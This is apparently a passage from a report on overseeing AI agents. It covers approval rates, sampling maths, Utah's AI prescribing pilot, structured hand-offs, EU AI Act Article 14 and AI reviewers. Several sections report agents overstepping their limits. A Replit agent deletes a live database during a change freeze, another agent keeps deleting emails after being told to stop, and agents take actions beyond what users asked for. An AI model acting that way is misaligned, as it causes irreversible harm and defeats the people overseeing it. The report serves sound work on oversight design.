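The table pairs each part of glue work with a form of oversight aimed at the way it usually fails.

| Part of glue work | Form of oversight | Support |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination | A named owner, and a test of the whole result from start to finish | Experiments with teams of AI agents |
| Finding context | A record of the sources the agent consulted | Experiments on the problem, few on the remedy |
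| Handling exceptions | Limits on the agent's authority, and actions that somebody can reverse | Mixed results for limits, only reasoning for reversibility |
| Accountability | Sign-off by someone with the information, time and power to refuse | Only reasoning |

For coordination, the sepsis experiment showed that a team can do as well as a single agent if one member has authority over the whole program and the safety requirements are in writing. That member was another AI agent, so the result is stronger evidence for having an owner than for having a human owner. Testing the whole result can be quick. The owner of the customer report could pick ten closed accounts at random and trace each one from the original records to the final count. If 4,000 of the 10,000 closed accounts were free trials, the chance that the sample would include no free trials is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%.

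A record of sources helps a reviewer see what an agent overlooked. When the agents in *WorkWorlds* had to search all of an employee's files, most of their failures involved evidence they hadn't read. A list of the files they opened would have exposed these failures to a reviewer who knew which files mattered. It would have helped much less with the other failures, or with a fact that nobody had written down. *The Checking Problem* comes closest to testing this kind of record. In that study, citations and stated confidence together roughly halved the share of output that people had to review.

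An agent needs to interrupt people less often when its actions can be undone, because a mistake then causes a smaller loss in the escalation rule. If the firm keeps deleted records for a month, a wrong deletion might cost $100 instead of $1,000. If a review costs $20, the agent then needs to ask only when its chance of error is above 20%, instead of 2%.

The evidence on limits is less encouraging. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved or rejected every action, and another had an AI reviewer do it. A third group set a rule in advance ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information,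 deleting things and reading private information.

The group with rules let through 148 overreaching actions, about 60% of the total. It blocked 14.5 percentage points less overreach than the AI reviewer and 20 points less than the group that had to approve each action, which implies that people who had to approve each action still let through about 40%.

The participants mostly didn't use their rules to set limits. They chose "ask" for 114 of the 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions themselves. The other 15 ran automatically under "allow" rules. Yan's three designs differ in several ways, so the experiment can't show why people with rules approved more. But it suggests that a firm should decide in advance what an agent must never do, rather than leave every awkward case to whoever is supervising it at the time.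 In *DelegationBench*, explicit written rules also helped three models decide correctly when to ask.

Researchers have not yet compared signatories who have the information, time and power to refuse with those who don't. The case for this kind of sign-off rests mainly on failures without it, as when Deloitte's reviewers missed invented references. A simple check is to count how often a signatory sends work back. If a tenth of drafts contain a serious mistake and someone has signed 100 in a row, that person almost certainly misses the mistakes or feels unable to refuse.

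### Approving each action

Requiring approval in advance can in principle prevent any harmful action, because the agent can't act until a person agrees. But Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of the programming agent's permission requests. That rate doesn't prove users are careless, because most requests are harmless. If 1% of requests were harmful and users rejected exactly those, they would approve 99%.

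Anthropic tested how much people catch by paying 1,053 professional testers to do a coding task. Partway through, it replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work, who might be more careful. People who click quickly through requests also reach their fiftieth sooner, which could explain some of the decline within sessions. But the decline is what we would expect from automation bias, the tendency to accept an automated system's output with too little scrutiny. In interviews for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one software practitioner described paying less attention as permission requests became familiar. Another often approved them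 without much thought when "in a rush to deliver something".

People who check an agent's results carefully may still be careless about its actions. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. Code review can miss harmful actions, because a command that deletes data or reads a password may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices approved actions without close review more often than others. This may be because heavy users hear about more incidents, but knowing about the danger evidently doesn't guarantee attention. The sample was not representative, so these figures could differ among developers in general.

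Frequent requests for approval can also lead people to give it up altogether. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks.

Users pay more attention to larger decisions. They reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents, compared with 3% of its permission requests. This doesn't show that people are better at catching mistakes in plans, because plans may deserve rejection more often. Still, a data scientist can judge a plan to count every closed account as a lost customer, but would learn almost nothing about how the analysis treats free trials from a request to run one more query.

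### Reviewing the finished work

Reviewing the finished report takes one sitting instead of dozens of interruptions, and the reviewer can check whether the report answers the manager's question. However, the review comes too late to prevent harmful actions. Wang and colleagues describe how, in July 2025, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a founder's live database during a freeze on changes, and the founder found out only afterwards.

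Review is also harder in some fields than in others. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, point out that programs can check software automatically and its errors show up quickly, while checking legal work requires a qualified practitioner. Experience with coding agents may therefore make review look easier than it will be elsewhere. The customer report is one of the harder cases, because the version that counts free trials reads just as well as the correct one.

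### Checking a sample

A firm that can't review everything can review cases chosen at random. If a share p of cases is faulty and the reviewer recognises every fault, the chance that n checks find at least one is:

chance of finding a fault = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

| Number of checks | If 2% of cases are faulty | If 0.1% of cases are faulty |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 64% | 5% |
| 150 | 95% | 14% |
| 500 | Over 99.9% | 39% |
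| 3,000 | Nearly 100% | 95% |

A firm that checks 150 cases will probably find a fault that affects one case in 50, but will probably miss one that affects one case in 1,000. It needs roughly 3 ÷ p checks for a 95% chance of finding a fault at least once, where p is the share of cases the fault affects.

Checking a small sample of agents' work can reveal a problem, but it misses most of the faults. If a firm's agents write 10,000 reports a year and 2% are faulty, a sample of 150 will contain about three of the 200 faulty reports. The other 197 or so have already gone out. Sampling therefore works best for measuring the failure rate and deciding whether to check more. It does little to protect the person who receives a particular report.

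Reviewers also miss faults. If they notice only half of them, the chance of catching at least one fault in 150 checks, at a 2% fault rate, falls from 95% to 78%, and the firm needs about 300 checks to get back to 95%. A firm can measure how often its reviewers miss faults by planting known errors in a few drafts, much as Anthropic did with the dangerous command.

A random sample can also waste effort when failures concentrate in exceptions. Suppose something blocked the agent in 200 of 10,000 runs, and 10% of those runs are faulty, compared with 0.1% of the rest. A random sample of 150 runs would have only about a 36% chance of including a faulty run. If the firm instead reviewed 120 of the blocked runs, it would find about 12 faults and have 30 checks left for ordinary runs. Those 30 checks are too few to find rare faults, so the firm would need to combine results from many months.

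### Watching with the power to stop

Monitoring lets the agent work freely while a person watches for problems. Experienced users of Claude Code seem to prefer this, since they approve fewer individual actions but interrupt more often. Anthropic, which published these findings in February 2026, noted that part of this shift might come from users changing their settings, because the product asked for approval of each action by default at the time.

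People find it harder to keep watching agents as the agents work for longer. Bainbridge thought people could watch for rare faults for only about half an hour. In the longest-running sessions, the time Claude Code worked before stopping rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes within three months, according to a summary of Anthropic's study in CFA UK's *Technology and Innovation Community*.

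Monitoring also fails if the action is too fast or the person watching has no reliable way to stop it. Nobody watching could have interrupted a deletion that takes a second. Yan cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting emails from her real inbox anyway, and didn't stop when she told it to. Someone who can only ask an agent to stop can't stop it if it ignores the request. Monitoring is better suited to slow work, such as sending a batch of letters over several hours, than to a single irreversible step.

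### Utah's prescribing pilot

A pilot in Utah combines several forms of review and relaxes them in stages. Since October 5, 2026, an AI system from Nolla Health has been prescribing acne treatments to adults without a doctor's visit. It can choose only from approved treatments applied to the skin, and it must block or escalate cases that are severe, involve pregnancy or otherwise fall outside its limits.

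| Stage | Patients | Review by physicians |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 100 | Two physicians approve every prescription before the patient gets it |
| Two | Up to 500 | A physician reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly |
| Three | Later patients | A physician reviews 10% of prescriptions each month, and every case with an escalation or side effect |

ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026) gives this schedule from the company's announcement. It broadly matches the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions*. ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026) instead describes one physician in the first stage, daily reviews in the second and a weekly sample in the third.

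To move to the next stage, Nolla needs at least 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. The first stage must last at least four weeks and the second at least eight, so sampling can't begin before the end of December. A severe adverse event sends every prescription back to full review by physicians. This design lets the state learn the failure rate while people are still checking everything, which addresses a problem firms face when they remove checks.

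The review covers enough patients to reveal common faults but not rare ones. If one patient in 1,000 had a serious reaction, there would be a 90% chance of seeing none among the first 100 patients and a 61% chance among 500. The restriction to mild treatments is therefore at least as important as the review. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy is less willing to test a use of AI when a wrong answer would do more harm or be harder to undo.

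The 10% sample is also less likely to catch a fault when the system writes few prescriptions, because the chance depends mainly on the number of checks, not the percentage. Suppose 2% of prescriptions are wrong. If the system writes 1,000 a month, the physician reviews 100 and has about an 88% chance of seeing a wrong one. If it writes 200, the physician reviews 20 and the chance falls to 35%. A minimum number of checks each month would avoid this.

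Nolla reports that clinicians agreed with more than 96% of its system's recommendations in real cases. Agreement is good evidence of quality only if the clinicians judge for themselves. The two physicians in the first stage work independently of each other, but both review a prescription the AI has already written, so automation bias could affect both. The test would be stronger if one of them chose a treatment before seeing the AI's choice.

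Utah changed one of these rules in an earlier pilot, in which an AI system from Doctronic renews existing prescriptions. According to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*, the pilot covered 192 drugs, and physicians were to review the first 250 patients in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. But 250 prescriptions averages only 1.3 per drug, so the system could have advanced to the next stage with almost no evidence about many of the drugs. The state now requires 250 prescriptions within each group of medications.

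In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board called for that pilot to be suspended. The state refused because a physician was still reviewing every renewal, according to the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026). The law firm Hooper Lundy notes that when the AI and the physicians disagreed, the reported incidents posed at most a "minor-to-moderate risk" to patients. In its *Letter to Utah Office of AI Policy* (2026), the campaign group Public Citizen objects to the later stages, warning of a path in which human review becomes "episodic rather than continuous". That is a fair description of the design, but continuous review might not be much safer if physicians who have reviewed many prescriptions approve them as readily as Anthropic's testers approved their fiftieth command.

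The pilot settles in advance who is responsible for mistakes. Every prescription goes out under a physician's licence, and Nolla must have malpractice insurance or cover the claims itself. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026) bars Nolla from excluding liability for physical harm in its terms of service. In the third stage, though, the physician won't have read roughly nine in ten of the prescriptions issued under their licence. Elish's worry about blame without control applies here, although Nolla's own liability makes the physician less likely to bear all the blame.

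The state also tries to protect escalation from commercial pressure. Companies must count it as a success when the AI passes a case to a person, and the state writes its agreements so that a company gains nothing by escalating less. Patients can ask for a physician at any time without giving a reason.

### Structured hand-offs between agents

When several agents share a job, a reviewer may spend much of the time finding out what happened between them. A structured hand-off is a message with fixed fields, which one agent has to fill in before the next one starts. The agent that fetches the customer data could send this one:

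| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Original request | The sales manager's question, copied word for word |
| Limits in force | Do not open payroll records. Only the finance director can change this |
| Work done | Fetched 10,000 accounts that closed this year |
| Sources | Customer table opened. Billing contracts not opened |
| Open question | 4,000 accounts never paid. Do they count as customers? |
| Who decides | The sales manager |

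The receiving agent rejects any message with an empty field. Work that depends on an open question waits until the named person has answered it. That person can read two lines instead of the whole log.

The main benefit comes from having each agent pass on the original request unchanged instead of summarising it. If each summary has a 95% chance of keeping each of ten conditions, all ten remain after three hand-offs only 21% of the time (0.95³⁰). Copying the request prevents this loss, though an agent may still ignore a condition.

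The limits need their own field near the top, since agents in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* often broke a restriction that came after a deadline or plan in a message. This doesn't prove that a form would fix the problem. The evidence is better for making an agent stop and read its messages. In the group-order experiment by Paliskara and colleagues, blocking checkout until the agent had done so fixed most of the failed cases with one model.

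A tidy form may also make the reviewer less suspicious when the agent has missed something. An agent that didn't notice the free trials, for example, will write "none" under open questions. The entry for sources should therefore link to the records themselves, so that another agent or a person can check them.

Inside one firm, a manager can require the form. Reid and colleagues explain that a firm loses this control when its agents deal with those of customers or suppliers, because no single organisation can impose rules on all of them. Before their agents began to work together, the firms would have to agree on the form's fields and on who may lift a limit.

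### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act will soon require human oversight of high-risk AI systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess people's credit or form part of a medical device. An agent that reports on lost customers would not normally count as high-risk.

Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, those people must be able to:

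- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or something similar.

Oversight measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, so the Act doesn't generally require a person to approve every action. Article 26 adds that organisations using a high-risk system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. This is close to sign-off by someone with the information and power to refuse, although neither article sets a minimum review time.

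The duties were originally due to take effect in August 2026 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus postponed these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, The National Law Review, 2026).

Article 14 of the EU AI Act lists abilities that overseers must have but sets no minimum for how many faults they must catch. A firm could teach its staff about automation bias and give them a stop button, and they could still miss most of an agent's dangerous actions. To find out whether its oversight is effective, the firm would have to measure how often its staff catch faults.

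### Whether oversight uses up the labour saved

Oversight can take as much human time as the work it replaces. Suppose a data scientist takes three hours to produce a report by hand, while an agent produces it in 60 actions. The next table compares the human time needed for 1,000 reports, using invented figures for how long each check takes.

| Arrangement | Human hours per 1,000 reports |
|---|---|
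| A person writes every report | 3,000 |
| A person approves every action, at three minutes each | 3,000 |
| A person approves every action, at 20 seconds each | 333 |
| A person reviews every finished report, at 12 minutes each | 200 |
| A person reviews a random sample of 150 reports, at 12 minutes each | 30 |

Careful approval of every action uses up all the time saved. Quick approval keeps most of the saving, but 20 seconds may be too short to understand what a query does. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* said that following an agent too closely turned a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The objection is much weaker for the other forms of review, provided that 12 minutes is enough. It won't be enough if the reviewer has to go back to the customer table and ask about trial accounts.

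Studies of programmers suggest that reviewing AI output takes considerable time and effort, though not always a prohibitive amount. Wu and colleagues cite one in which programmers using the code-completion tool Copilot spent about a fifth of their time checking its suggestions. In another study they cite, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them faster. The tools in both studies are now well out of date. In the 2026 survey, most developers reported a lighter workload with agents, but many found supervision mentally demanding. Since developers in the earlier study misjudged their speed, those in the survey could also be wrong about saving time.

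### The case for AI reviewers

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired, which makes it attractive for routine approvals. Claude Code's auto mode has an AI system check each action and block those that look destructive, irreversible or outside the user's own environment. It has been the default for new sessions on several plans since August 2026. Anthropic ran auto mode on the same dangerous commands it had shown to the 1,053 testers. The published totals break down as follows.

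| | AI reviewer blocked the command | AI reviewer allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected the command | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The AI reviewer caught 89%, and its rate did not fall during long sessions. Adding human approval would have raised the number of commands caught only from 937 to 943, or 89.6%. The testers rejected 15% of the commands that the AI reviewer caught but only 5% of those it missed, which are the ones the firm would most need them to reject. Someone who clicks through requests therefore adds little as a second check.

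These figures come from the company that makes the product, and the commands were clearly dangerous. The AI reviewer let 11% of them through, as Willison points out, though he agrees that auto mode is better than constant requests for approval. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Of those with manual approval, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment, because users chose their own mode and may have used the two modes for different work. The severity ratings also came from another AI model.

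The AI reviewer had no such advantage in Yan's experiment, where people who approved every action blocked about 60% of the overreach and the AI reviewer blocked about 54%. There were only 18 requests, so people had little time to get bored. The reviewers also had to recognise whether an action went beyond what the user had asked for, even though it might be harmless in itself. AI may be much better than people at spotting a dangerous command but no better at knowing what a user wants.

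For most firms, it would make sense to have AI check the many small actions and to reserve people's attention for plans, open questions and irreversible steps. But an AI reviewer won't catch the agent's mistake if it shares the agent's wrong assumption about what "leaving" means, and it can't be held accountable for the report. The firm should also test the AI reviewer the way it tests its staff. It could prepare a few reports that wrongly count free trials as lost customers, mix them in with the ordinary ones, and record how many the AI reviewer and the data scientist each catch.
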